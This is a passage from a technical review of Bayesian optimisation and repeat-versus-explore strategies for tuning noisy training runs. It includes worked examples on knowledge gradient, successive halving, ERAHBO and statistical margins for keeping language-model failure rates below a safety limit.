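However, noisy expected improvement never repeats a setting, because each draw fixes the true means of all tried settings and so leaves nothing to gain from running one again. Letham and colleagues accept this because runs close to a promising setting can improve the surrogate's estimate for it. That works for a penalty weight, which can change by a small amount, but not for a choice between unrelated audit rules. The criterion also assumes that the developer can identify the tried setting with the best true mean at the end, but with a noise of 4.4 points they may well pick another.

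### The value of a better final choice

The *knowledge gradient* measures how much a run is expected to improve the developer's final choice. If the search stopped now, the developer would choose the setting with the highest predicted mean. After another run, the predictions change, and a different setting may have the highest one. The criterion is the expected rise in that maximum:

KG(*x*) = E[highest predicted mean after a run at *x*] − highest predicted mean now

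The value of a run at *x* can be estimated by simulation. A program draws a possible score for the run, updates the surrogate as if that score had occurred, records the new highest predicted mean, and averages over many draws. A run can be valuable even if its setting still ranks second afterward, because it may raise the prediction for a similar setting. According to Frazier, this measure's advantage over expected improvement is small without noise and substantial with it.

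When beliefs about the settings are independent, no simulation is needed. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) points out that a spreadsheet is enough for this case. Extended to *r* runs of the same setting, the calculation is

*w* = *s*² / √(*s*² + *σ*²/*r*)

KG = *w* × (φ(*d*/*w*) − (*d*/*w*) × Φ(−*d*/*w*))

where *s* is the standard deviation of the belief about the setting, *σ* is the run noise and *d* is the gap between its predicted mean and the best of the others. The quantity *w* is the standard deviation of the change that the new runs will make to the prediction.

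Suppose setting A has a known mean of 0, while setting B has a predicted mean of −1 with a standard deviation of 2. Run noise has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A single run of B moves its predicted mean 17% of the way from −1 to the new score, because 4/(4 + 19.36) = 0.17. B would have to score above 4.8 to overtake A, which happens in 11% of runs. In the other 89%, the developer keeps A. On average, the run raises the expected score of the chosen setting by 0.046 points.

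| Runs of B | Expected gain in the final choice | Gain per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.032 |
| Unlimited | 0.396 | – |

Two runs are worth more than twice as much as one, because a single noisy run can rarely change the decision but makes a second run more likely to change it. After the second run, each additional run adds less than the one before.

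This matters because the knowledge gradient normally measures the gain from only one more run. Suppose there is also a setting C, with a predicted mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. One run of C is worth 0.050, slightly more than one run of B, so the rule picks C. But two runs of B are worth 0.104, compared with 0.090 for two runs of C and at most 0.096 for one run of each. A developer who has to commit two runs should therefore give both to B. Comparing the highest gain per run over different numbers of runs would have led to B, because two runs of B gain 0.052 per run and one run of C gains 0.050.

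Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, analyse this effect for choices among a fixed list of options. They show that when many options look identical beforehand, ignoring some completely is often better than spreading the budget equally. For instance, consider a budget of 20 runs for 20 settings, where the true means have a standard deviation of 3 points and the run noise has a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If every setting is run once, the chosen setting is on average 1.8 points better than a random one. If only ten settings are run, twice each, the average advantage is 2.0 points.

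Expected improvement and the entropy criteria below also look only one run ahead. A computer could in principle plan all the remaining runs together, but there are so many possible sequences that this is extremely hard. When he wrote his tutorial, Frazier judged that the errors and extra computation of approximate planning often outweighed its benefit.

The knowledge gradient has the same units as the score, so a developer can compare it with the cost of a run and stop when another run is no longer worth the money. It is risk-neutral, so a developer who cares about the worst runs needs a surrogate that models a measure of those runs instead of the mean, and far more data to fit it.

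### Learning where the optimum lies or how high it is

Other criteria measure information directly, using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a list of options with probabilities *p*ᵢ is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits, so two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum.

Hennig and Schuler (2011), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, start from the probability that each setting is the best one. *Entropy search* picks the run that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the location *x*\* of the optimum the most:

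ES(*x*) = H[*x*\*] − E[H[*x*\* after a score *y* at *x*]]

Hennig and Schuler criticise expected improvement because it uses only the prediction for the candidate setting. A run also changes what the developer knows about other settings, and the most informative run may not be at the setting most likely to be best. For example, a narrow range of penalty weights may be the most promising, while a run in a wider, less promising range would rule out more possibilities.

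The formula is expensive to evaluate, because a program has to work out the distribution of the optimum's location again for every possible score. Hernández-Lobato, Hoffman and Ghahramani (2014), in *Predictive Entropy Search for Efficient Global Optimization of Black-box Functions*, therefore turned it round. The information that a score gives about the location equals the information that the location gives about the score:

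PES(*x*) = H[*y*] − E[H[*y* if the optimum is at *x*\*]]

The program draws possible functions from the surrogate, finds where each has its optimum, and calculates how much more precisely it could predict the next score given that location. This gain would equal the one used in entropy search if both were calculated exactly, but the two methods use different approximations, so they can choose different runs.

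Noise enters this formula openly. If knowing the optimum's location would reduce the variance of the candidate's predicted mean from *s*² to *s*\*², the information is approximately

½ log₂((*s*² + *σ*²)/(*s*\*² + *σ*²))

averaged over possible locations. A reduction from 6 to 3 is worth half a bit when there is no noise. When run noise is 4.4 points, it is worth only 0.09 bits, because most of the variation in the next score would come from chance.

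*Max-value entropy search* replaces the location of the optimum with its height *f*\*, the highest true mean of any setting:

MES(*x*) = H[*y*] − E[H[*y* if the highest true mean is *f*\*]]

Wang and Jegelka (2017) introduced this method in *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization*, mainly to save computation. The height of the maximum is a single number however many hyperparameters there are, so it is much easier to sample than its location. They report that the method found good settings at least as quickly as the two location-based methods.

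Their fast formula is doubtful when runs are noisy, though. It assumes that the next score can't exceed *f*\*, but a single run can exceed it by luck even though a setting's mean can't. The formula depends only on the predicted mean and its standard deviation, so it gives a steady setting and an erratic one the same value if those two numbers match. A developer whose settings differ in run noise should add the noise back or use another criterion.

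### When the criteria disagree

The knowledge gradient scores a possible run by how much it is expected to improve the setting we then choose, while entropy search scores it by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about which setting is best. Suppose the current setting has a known mean of 0. A close variant has a predicted mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a long shot has a predicted mean of −3 with a standard deviation of 3. For simplicity, assume a run reveals the true mean exactly.

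| Next run | Knowledge gradient | Entropy search |
|---|---|---|
| Close variant | 0.20 points | 0.86 bits |
| Long shot | 0.25 points | 0.56 bits |

Entropy search picks the close variant because it has an even chance of beating the current setting. The knowledge gradient picks the long shot, which probably isn't better but would bring a much larger gain if it were. The knowledge gradient's choice is more useful to a developer who only wants a good safety setting, since it matters little which of two nearly equal settings is better.

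The best score can be uncertain even when it is clear which setting is best. Suppose one setting has a predicted mean of 90 with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others are known to be at 80. Another run can hardly change the choice, so the knowledge gradient and entropy search both assign it a value close to zero. Max-value entropy search, computed with the run noise of 4.4 points, assigns a run of the leading setting 0.14 bits of information about the best score. That run would be wasted in a search for the best setting, but it could be useful if the developer has to report how safe the recipe is.

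### Comparisons under noise

Letham and colleagues compared four methods on four mathematical test functions with two to six parameters. The settings also had to meet one or two limits on other noisy outcomes. Each search began with five settings and then added nine batches of five. The researchers repeated every search 100 times with new noise.

Noisy expected improvement gave the best results overall. A version of predictive entropy search matched it on one function, but on the other three did worse than even expected improvement with simple adjustments for noise. Without noise, noisy expected improvement and the adjusted version are the same method, so the difference between them came from how they handled noise. All four methods took about ten seconds per iteration.

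These conditions favoured the surrogate, because the noise was normally distributed and every method received the true noise variance, which a developer with one run per setting doesn't know. Letham and colleagues also used their method in two experiments at Facebook. One tuned seven settings that affect server speed, testing 30 initial configurations and then 70 chosen by the method. The later configurations used less processor time, and the results went into the open-source software. But the experiment included no other method, so it can't show that a simpler search would have done worse.

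This comparison left out the knowledge gradient because nobody had adapted it to limits on other outcomes. Letham and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Picheny and others, which tested many criteria on noisy problems without such limits. The knowledge gradient and a modified expected improvement generally did best there. No single criterion seems to be best on every problem. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* notes that a much simpler rule, which ranks settings by the upper end of an interval around their predicted mean, can work extremely well if the interval's width is properly tuned.

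There is little evidence from language-model training. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to solve school mathematics problems by writing short Prolog programs. A Bayesian search with a Gaussian process tuned the learning rate, batch size and several other hyperparameters in 12 trials, but it did not improve on the original setting's accuracy of 89.87%.

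This result is weak evidence against Bayesian optimisation. Twelve trials are few for tuning six hyperparameters (a seventh was listed but had only one permitted value). The model's design had also won an earlier comparison on validation accuracy, so its score may have been partly luck and therefore hard to beat. A fair test would give random search the same number of runs, retrain the best model from each search with new seeds, and repeat both searches several times.

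### When the surrogate is wrong

Every criterion relies on the surrogate's estimate of the noise. Suppose the developer in the example with settings A and B enters the test's standard error of 1.9 points as the run noise, although runs vary by 4.4. The calculated value of one run of B rises from 0.046 to 0.21. The developer will also overreact to the score, switching to B after 35% of runs instead of 11%. On average, the true mean of their final choice will be 0.04 points lower than if they had skipped the run.

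Estimating the noise from the search itself is difficult when each setting has only one run. If a penalty weight of 2 scores 84 and a weight of 2.2 scores 76, either the noise is large or the true mean changes sharply between them. A surrogate that attributes the difference to the weights will treat every score as nearly exact. Developers usually choose the kernel's parameters by *maximum likelihood*, taking the values that make the observed scores most probable. With little data this can produce implausible values, so Frazier describes using a prior to favour plausible values, or averaging the predictions over many possible values. Repeating one setting gives more direct evidence of the noise, because two runs of the same setting can differ only through noise.

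Even then, a dozen runs would give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation if they all used one setting, and a search also has to use them to estimate how the hyperparameters affect the score.

Constant, normally distributed noise may be a reasonable assumption for ordinary training near a good setting. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) examined random searches with 1,024 settings on each of three tasks, including pretraining a language model with 33 million weights. It tested both parts of the assumption and reports that variation between seeds is normally distributed and equally large for different settings. It measured prediction loss and error rates, which usually change smoothly.

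In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the calculated variance between runs was about 42 times as large when the penalty for cheating had a weight of 1 as when it had a weight of 10. A surrogate that uses one noise level for both weights would rely too heavily on runs at the lower weight and too little on runs at the higher one. Average cheating also fell steeply between weights of 0.5 and 1. A kernel suited to gradual changes would smooth out this drop, which is probably what the developer most needs to locate.

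A developer can handle unequal noise by scoring each setting several times and passing the measured variance to the surrogate. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) did this when tuning language models that simulate people's answers in behavioural experiments. The repeated evaluations needed no new training, so they took much less compute than repeated training runs would. The paper also warns against dropping failed evaluations, because the surrogate would then have no evidence that those settings are unstable, and the search could keep returning to them. It penalised failed evaluations instead. A developer can penalise collapsed training runs too, but the size of the penalty then influences which settings the search avoids.

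A normal distribution describes the noise poorly when runs end in distinct states. In the earlier example, nine runs in ten of a setting fail on 4% of harmful requests and the tenth fails on 40%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 24% of runs below a failure rate of zero. If the setting is run twice, both runs will score 4% in 81% of cases, and a surrogate that estimates the noise from them will estimate it as zero. It may be better to use one surrogate for the probability of a bad run and another for the scores of the good runs. The first surrogate can learn only from settings with enough runs to show how often they go wrong.

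## When is it better to repeat a setting than to try a new one?

With a budget of 40 training runs, a developer could try 40 settings once each or five settings eight times each. Trying 40 settings is more likely to include a very good one, but the developer is less likely to recognise it after a single run. Almost all experiments on this choice use control tasks and video games, and the few on language models do not concern safety.

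### Splitting 40 runs

Suppose the developer runs each of *k* settings *n* times and keeps the one with the best average. In the standing example, true means have a standard deviation of *τ* = 3 points between settings, and scores have one of *σ* = 4.4 points between runs. The averages therefore have a standard deviation of √(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*). The highest of them lies *M*ₖ of these standard deviations above the mean of the sweep, where *M*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. The share of this lead that survives on average is the same as for any sweep's winner:

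*ρ* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Multiplying the lead by this share gives

expected true gain = *M*ₖ × √(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*) × *ρ* = *τ* × *M*ₖ × √*ρ*

For 40 settings run once, the gain over a random setting is 3 × 2.16 × √0.317, or 3.7 points. For 20 settings run twice, it is 3 × 1.87 × √0.482, or 3.9 points. The table gives the same calculation for other splits and for run-to-run standard deviations half and twice as large.

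| Settings × runs of each | *σ* = 2.2 | *σ* = 4.4 | *σ* = 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 × 2 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 × 4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 × 8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

With 40 runs, trying 40 settings once each works better than trying 20 settings twice each as long as *σ* is below about 3 points, which is also the spread between settings. When *σ* is above about 5.7 points, four runs per setting work better than two.

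Two runs per setting is sensible when nobody knows the noise level, because it comes within 0.3 points of the best split in every column. The 20 pairs also provide an estimate of *σ*, whereas 40 single runs can't separate *σ* from the spread between settings. If runs scatter equally under all settings, the 95% interval for *σ* is about 0.77 to 1.44 times the estimate.

The best number of repeats per setting rises with the budget. Going from 40 settings to 400 raises *M*ₖ only from 2.16 to 2.97, so a developer with 400 runs does best by running about 80 settings five times each. That gains 6.1 points, compared with 5.0 from running 400 settings once each.

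### Repeating only the leaders

An equal split uses many of its repeats on settings that have already done badly. The developer could instead run 20 settings once and then give the best five four more runs each, which also takes 40 runs. Under the same assumptions, the expected gain is about 4.4 points, half a point more than the best equal split. In about a third of such sweeps, the truly best setting misses the top five because its only run was unlucky. The expected gain is still higher because other good settings usually remain among the five.

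The right number of repeats depends on how much the good candidates differ. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search in which a language model makes 60 noisy measurements of protein variants and then names the best one. Each measurement can test a new variant or repeat an old one. They compared five language models with simple scripted strategies. On an artificial set of variants, the two strategies that had no inside information used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats. On two sets of real protein data with the same relative noise, the best strategy used at most 1%. The good variants in the artificial set are probably too similar to tell apart with single measurements. With more noise, repeats helped on the protein data too.

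Karim and Keon divide the final shortfall into exploration loss, from never measuring the better candidates, and selection loss, from naming the wrong one among those measured. In the artificial set, three of the language models used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats, and most of their shortfall came from exploration loss. On one protein dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 variants in 60 measurements. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% of its measurements on repeats in the artificial set, and its selection loss was larger than its exploration loss because it often named a variant it had measured only once.

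The researchers then replaced Gemini's last round with repeats of its leading variants, which recovered about a quarter of the selection loss. They conclude that confirmation probably has to happen throughout the search. However, a round contains only four measurements, so the result doesn't rule out that a larger final stage, such as the 20 extra runs in the calculation above, could be enough.

A surrogate model changes the choice again, because each run also improves predictions for similar settings. In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) worked out when a repeat improves a Gaussian process more than a new location does. In one example with five tried locations, changing the noise only at untried locations was enough to switch the best sixth run from a new location to a repeat. They also derived a noise level above which repeating is always better. An untried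 penalty weight is therefore less attractive to a developer if its runs are likely to be erratic. But Binois and colleagues wanted predictions that are accurate everywhere, whereas a developer looking for the best setting has no reason to measure the bad ones precisely.

### Successive halving and racing

*Successive halving* saves compute by ending weak runs early. As *DEHB* (2021) describes the method, it starts many random settings on a small budget, usually a short training time, keeps the best fraction, and gives the survivors a larger budget. It repeats this until the last survivors have trained in full. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a case with 81 settings that keeps a third each time:

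| Round | Settings | Training time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | *r* | 81*r* |
| 2 | 27 | 3*r* | 81*r* |
| 3 | 9 | 9*r* | 81*r* |
| 4 | 3 | 27*r* | 81*r* |

The whole search takes 324*r*, as much as 12 full runs, while training all 81 settings in full would take 81.

An unlucky run can eliminate a good setting in any round. If first-round scores vary as in the standing example, and a short run ranks settings as well as a full one, the truly best of the 81 settings has about a 14% chance of missing the top third. Later rounds may not correct such errors. If each round only continues the surviving settings' existing runs, it scores the same lucky or unlucky runs again, which reduces the uncertainty about those runs but not about the settings.

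Short runs can also mislead systematically. In the penalty experiments by Jiang and colleagues, cheating at λ = 1 disappeared only well after step 120, so a first round that ended at step 120 would probably have rejected this weight. *Hyperband* (2016) lists settings that learn at very different speeds as an open problem. Its method repeats successive halving with progressively longer first rounds, so some searches give slow settings time to improve. *DEHB* notes that this makes Hyperband at most a constant factor slower than random search.

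Early elimination also failed under noise in the federated learning experiment by Kuo and colleagues, in several cases doing no better than random guessing. This was partly because the researchers, to protect privacy, had to add more noise to each score when a method made more selections, which put early elimination at a disadvantage. Variation between training runs doesn't grow with the number of selections, so successive halving may perform better under it than that experiment suggests.

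*Racing* gives every setting a complete run with a first seed, then a second, and after each round a statistical test eliminates the settings that are clearly worse than the leader. *AdaStop*, the sequential test for comparing algorithms, works on a similar principle. In the standing example, a test at the 5% level with known noise requires a gap of about 12 points after one run per setting and 5.5 points after five. With 20 settings, the first round would eliminate roughly a third, including the truly best one about 6% of the time. Racing is therefore less likely than a fixed cut to lose a good setting, but it spends more runs on mediocre ones.

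*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a related rule for software that tunes aerospace control systems. The software first measures how much scores vary between seeds, and it adds a second seed to a comparison only when the first is inconclusive. It later reruns the top few settings with new seeds. An improvement counts only if it exceeds the seed noise by a set margin and the result meets all constraints on every seed.

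### Many settings or repeated settings in reinforcement learning

In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) compared repeating settings with trying new ones, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They tuned four hyperparameters for balancing a pole on a cart and two for swinging a pendulum upright. Each search could train 100 models. Random search ran each setting one, three or five times, and Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement ran each one once or three times. They then trained each search's chosen setting 20 more times with different seeds. They repeated the searches 40 times for the cart and 15 times for the pendulum.

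The table shows the average reward in those final runs. Higher is better, so for the pendulum a value closer to zero is better.

| Search method | Cart, 25 runs | Cart, 100 runs | Pendulum, 25 runs | Pendulum, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 1 run per setting | 112.0 | 139.1 | −481.8 | −449.3 |
| Random search, 3 runs | 85.6 | 123.0 | −546.1 | −490.2 |
| Random search, 5 runs | 69.6 | 105.7 | −694.0 | −444.6 |
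| Expected improvement, 1 run | 136.5 | 148.5 | −497.2 | −467.5 |
| Expected improvement, 3 runs | 93.7 | 151.9 | −553.1 | −436.9 |
| Noisy expected improvement | 149.7 | 158.3 | −474.7 | −387.3 |
| Successive halving | 125.2 | 134.4 | −482.0 | −472.6 |

Hertel and colleagues conclude that repeats don't help. That is clearly true with 25 runs, where running each setting five times leaves only five settings to choose from. With 100 runs, the evidence is mixed. Expected improvement did slightly better with three runs per setting than with one on both tasks, and random search did slightly better with five than with one on the pendulum. The results of different searches overlapped widely, so these small differences could be due to chance. Still, repeats caught up as the budget grew, which is what we would expect from the 40-run calculation.

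Hertel and colleagues found that noisy expected improvement did best on both tasks at every budget they checked, even though it never repeats a setting exactly. Runs of neighbouring settings probably provided some of the information that repeats would have, since all the hyperparameters in these searches could change by small amounts. Successive halving started ahead of random search on the cart but had fallen behind at 100 runs, and it was never ahead on the pendulum.

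### Repeating a setting until it is ruled out

A developer who wants a reliable setting has to repeat at least some of them, because one run contains no information about spread. Makarova and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with RAHBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that maximises a setting's mean-variance score, which is its mean minus *α* times the variance between its runs. RAHBO runs each chosen setting a fixed number of times and calculates the average and variance of the scores. One surrogate learns from the averages and another from the variances. Each gives a range for its prediction, and together they give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for the mean-variance score:

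upper bound = upper bound of the mean − *α* × lower bound of the variance

lower bound = lower bound of the mean − *α* × upper bound of the variance

The next setting to run is the one with the highest upper bound, which may be high because the setting looks good or because little is known about it.

The fixed number of runs wastes compute on settings that soon turn out to be poor. Che and colleagues therefore developed ERAHBO, which keeps the two surrogates but decides during the search how often to repeat each setting. It works as follows:

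1. Find the highest lower bound among the settings already tried. This is a cautious estimate of how good the incumbent is.
2. Pick the setting with the highest upper bound and run it twice.
3. Update both surrogates. If the setting's upper bound has fallen to the incumbent's lower bound or below, stop repeating it.
4. Otherwise run it again, up to a maximum of 20 runs in their tests.

For example, suppose that *α* = 0.1 and the incumbent's mean lies between 80 and 84, with a variance between 10 and 30. Its lower bound is 80 − 3 = 77. After two runs, a new setting has a mean between 70 and 82 and a variance between 5 and 60. Its upper bound is 82 − 0.5 = 81.5, which is above 77, so it gets another run. After five runs, the ranges have narrowed to 72–78 for the mean and 12–40 for the variance. The upper bound is now 78 − 1.2 = 76.8, which is below 77, so the search moves to another setting.

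The number of runs needed to rule out a setting grows with the inverse square of its distance from the incumbent's lower bound, so a setting half as far away can take four times as many runs. The 20-run maximum limits how many runs the search uses on near-ties. A setting that continues to look good is never ruled out and gets all 20 runs.

Repeating a setting could be useful for safety, where a rare bad run may be the main concern. If one run in ten of a setting goes badly wrong, the chance of seeing at least one bad run is 19% with two runs and 88% with 20. ERAHBO does the extra runs only for settings that still look promising.

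Che and colleagues tested the method on 19 combinations of a reinforcement learning algorithm and a task. The tasks included simulated robots, classic control problems and puzzles in small grid worlds. Every search drew its scores from their stored results for 512 settings, each run with 50 seeds. They repeated each search 20 times from new starting settings and ranked four methods by the mean-variance score of the setting each method found.

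| Method | Average final rank | Runs to close a quarter of the initial gap | Runs to close three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERAHBO, 2 to 20 runs per setting | 1.79 | 41 | 194 |
| RAHBO, 2 runs | 2.37 | 81 | 148 |
| RAHBO, 20 runs | 2.42 | 62 | 305 |
| Risk-neutral search, 20 runs | 3.42 | 84 | 359 |

The gap is the distance between the starting settings and the best available setting. The run counts are averages over the 15 and 11 combinations where every method got that far.

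ERAHBO beat both versions of RAHBO on 7 of the 19 combinations and at least one of them on 16. Its advantage in rank was statistically significant against RAHBO with 20 runs and the risk-neutral search, but not against RAHBO with two runs, which did very well on some tasks and very badly on others. Che and colleagues also tested RAHBO with five fixed numbers of runs between 2 and 20, and ERAHBO overtook all of these versions only after about 750 training runs. Few developers could train a language model that many times. With a budget of 40 runs, a developer could expect to close about a quarter of the gap.

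The method did worst in the grid worlds, where few settings perform well. Until the search finds a good setting to compare others against, it struggles to rule out poor ones, so it keeps repeating them instead of looking for better ones. On one puzzle, the method took 1,238 runs to close a quarter of the gap, while RAHBO with two runs per setting took 13. The researchers largely fixed this by making it easier to abandon a setting early in the search and harder later. A safety search could have the same problem if only a narrow range of penalty weights prevents cheating without making the model useless.

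The tests have other limitations. All four methods ran at least some settings more than once, so the results don't show whether ERAHBO would beat noisy expected improvement on the average score when each setting is run only once. Che and colleagues placed the stopping bounds only one standard deviation from the prediction, which saves runs but lets a few bad results eliminate a good setting. Their theoretical guarantee applies when the number of runs is fixed before the scores come in, so it doesn't cover the stopping rule. They also removed settings that produced invalid scores, including 182 of the 512 for one simulated robot. In a real search, those runs would have used up part of the budget, and a developer would need a rule for scoring them.

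### How many settings are enough

Repeating runs helps little if the search never tried a good setting. In the standing example, a developer who tries only five settings can gain at most 3 × 1.16, or 3.5 points, even with unlimited runs of each. Trying forty settings once each gains 3.7 points.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* covers models trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour from robotics, navigation and Atari games, typically with 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of 731 combinations, scores varied more between settings than between seeds of one setting. The figure fell to 83% without the extreme settings.

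On the robotics and navigation tasks, most of the improvement in the best observed score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari games, the ranking agreed fairly well with the final one after 10 to 25 settings, while the best score kept rising. The study recommends 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. Part of the later rise in the best score may be selection bias, because each setting in the sweep was run only once.

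Among the best-scoring quarter of settings, scores varied about as much as they did between seeds. Because each score includes the luck of its run, many of these settings may be almost equally good. The comparison is only approximate, because selecting the top quarter also narrows the spread. Trying new settings is useful while the search still contains large differences, and repeats become more useful once it has found a group of leading settings with similar scores. The calculation with 20 single runs followed by repeats of the best five uses the same order.

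Results from earlier tasks can reduce the exploration needed. The researchers took the top tenth of settings on other tasks and used the median value of each hyperparameter. On 25 tasks not used to choose these values, they gave a normalised score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the software's default settings and 0.93 after full tuning.

### Repeats in language-model searches

In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), teams of AI agents proposed changes to the training code of a small GPT model and kept those that lowered its prediction error. The agents repeated a test with a second seed only when the improvement was no larger than the measured noise between seeds, and they adopted the change only if it succeeded again.

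Repeating only the results that look slightly good takes few extra runs, but it accepts larger improvements after one run, even though a long search will produce some by luck. If the noise limit is two standard deviations and the current version's mean is known exactly, about two in every 100 changes with no effect will exceed the limit. A good change whose first run scores badly by chance is also never repeated.

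*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested acceptance rules in an experiment with hypotheses fixed in advance. A language model repeatedly rewrote an instruction, and the loop kept versions that scored better. On a question-classification task, scoring each version on more examples raised the final gain on new examples from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for one with 7 billion. The special acceptance rules did not improve whole runs. No training took place between versions, and the noise came from evaluation, where more examples can reduce it. The equivalent remedy for training variance is more runs, which take far more compute than extra examples, so a cautious acceptance rule might be more useful there. None of these experiments tested such a rule on training variance for a safety setting.

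## How can a safety limit be kept when the safety score is noisy?

Many developers want the most useful model that meets a fixed safety limit, such as failing on at most 5% of harmful requests. The earlier sections instead assumed that a better score always means a better setting. Search methods for this problem come from general machine learning and engineering. Research on adjusting a penalty during training comes mostly from simulated control tasks, with some language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026.

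### A weighted sum or a fixed limit

A developer who puts usefulness and safety into one score usually subtracts a multiple of the failure rate:

score = usefulness − weight × failure rate

Suppose a developer scores each setting as its usefulness minus a weight times its failure rate in percentage points. One setting has a usefulness of 80 points and a failure rate of 4%, and another has 90 points and 9%. With a weight of 1, the more useful setting scores higher, by 81 to 76. Raising the weight to 3 puts the safer one ahead, by 68 to 63, but a new setting with 96 points and a failure rate of 9% would score 69 and beat both. Whatever the weight, a large enough gain in usefulness can make up for any failure rate. If the developer instead sets a limit of 5% on the failure rate, every setting that fails 9% of the time is rejected, however useful it is.

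A limit is cruder in other ways. It treats failure rates of 1% and 4.9% as equally good, and 5.1% and 40% as equally bad. The developer also has to decide what the limit *L* applies to:

one checkpoint: *μ* + *u* ≤ *L*

the recipe's average: *μ* ≤ *L*

the share of runs over the limit: P(*μ* + *u* > *L*) ≤ *α*

A *chance constraint* limits the share of runs that exceed the safety limit to *α*, the share the developer tolerates. Suppose a recipe's failure rate averages 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. The average meets a 5% limit, but if the rates are normally distributed, about 16% of runs exceed it. To reduce that share to 5%, the average has to be about 3.4% or lower.

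A release decision should use a limit on the checkpoint. A chance constraint is more useful for a recipe that the developer will run again, because it shows how often a new run will probably be unusable. However, it ignores how bad the unusable runs are. If one run in ten may exceed a 5% failure limit, setting A from the earlier example passes, even though its bad runs fail on 40% of harmful requests. Setting B is rejected because its runs always fail on 8%.

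Chance constraints can also apply to prompts within a single run. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses one to protect a language model's safety during fine-tuning. It measures how far fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of the safe answer on each of 5,000 safety examples. A limit of 0.1 on the average drop would allow a drop of 1 on one example in ten, making its safe answer about a third as probable, if the others stayed the same. The paper's constraint instead allows drops of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of examples.

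Training can't use this count directly, because the count jumps when an example crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is 0 for an unchanged example, 1 for an example at the threshold and 10 for a drop of 1. Since every example over the threshold adds at least 1, keeping the ramp's average below 0.05 keeps the share of examples over the threshold below 5%. The training algorithm takes an ordinary fine-tuning step if that step satisfies the constraint, and otherwise corrects the step as little as possible to satisfy it.

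The guarantee assumes exact values, but each training step estimates them from a small batch of examples. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore suggest adding a buffer by training to a stricter limit than the real one. They report that their method did better than existing defences on three models with 4 to 9 billion weights, using three seeds for each result. The constraint covers only the safety examples used in training and doesn't limit how many runs of the recipe turn out badly.

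### How unsafe checkpoints pass

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints against a 5% limit, with 250 new prompts for each. Every checkpoint truly fails on 6% of such prompts, so all ten should be rejected. The measured failure rate has a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94/250), or 1.5 percentage points. The limit is only 1 point below the true rate, so each checkpoint passes with a probability of about 25%. The chance that at least one passes is

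1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

A developer who releases the first checkpoint that passes will therefore almost certainly release an unsafe one.

A *safety margin* makes this less likely. Instead of comparing the measured rate with the limit, the developer requires its 95% upper confidence bound to lie below the limit:

measured rate + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 5%

With 250 prompts, the measured rate then has to be about 2.5% or lower. The table shows how often checkpoints with true failure rates of 6% and 4% pass.

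| Rule | True rate 6% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate below 5%, 250 prompts | 25% | 75% |
| Upper bound below 5%, 250 prompts | 1% | 16% |
| Upper bound below 5%, 4,000 prompts | almost 0% | 85% |

When the test is small, the margin rejects most acceptable checkpoints. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error falls to a quarter of its value on the small test, so the developer can keep the same protection and accept most of the acceptable checkpoints.

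These figures assume that prompts are independent, that measured rates are normally distributed, and that the standard error is the same for both true rates. An exact binomial bound allows at most 6 failures in 250 prompts. Under that bound, 0.6% of checkpoints with a true failure rate of 6% would pass, as would 13% of those with a true rate of 4%. With 4,000 prompts, just over 90% of the checkpoints with a true rate of 4% would pass.

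The 95% bound applies to one checkpoint at a time. If ten checkpoints were exactly at the limit, at least one would pass in 40% of cases. The developer can use a 99.5% bound for each of the ten, or test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

A safety margin for a training recipe has to allow for differences between runs, which testing more prompts doesn't reduce. Suppose five runs have an average failure rate of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, with negligible evaluation noise. If the rates are normally distributed, the 95% upper bound on the recipe's average is 3.6%. But the 95% upper bound on the level that 95% of future runs stay below is 5.5%, so five runs don't show that 95% of future runs would meet a 5% limit. Twenty runs with the same average and spread would lower the second bound to 4.4%. Without assuming a normal distribution, the developer would need 59 runs, all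 within the limit, to show with 95% confidence that 95% of future runs would meet it.

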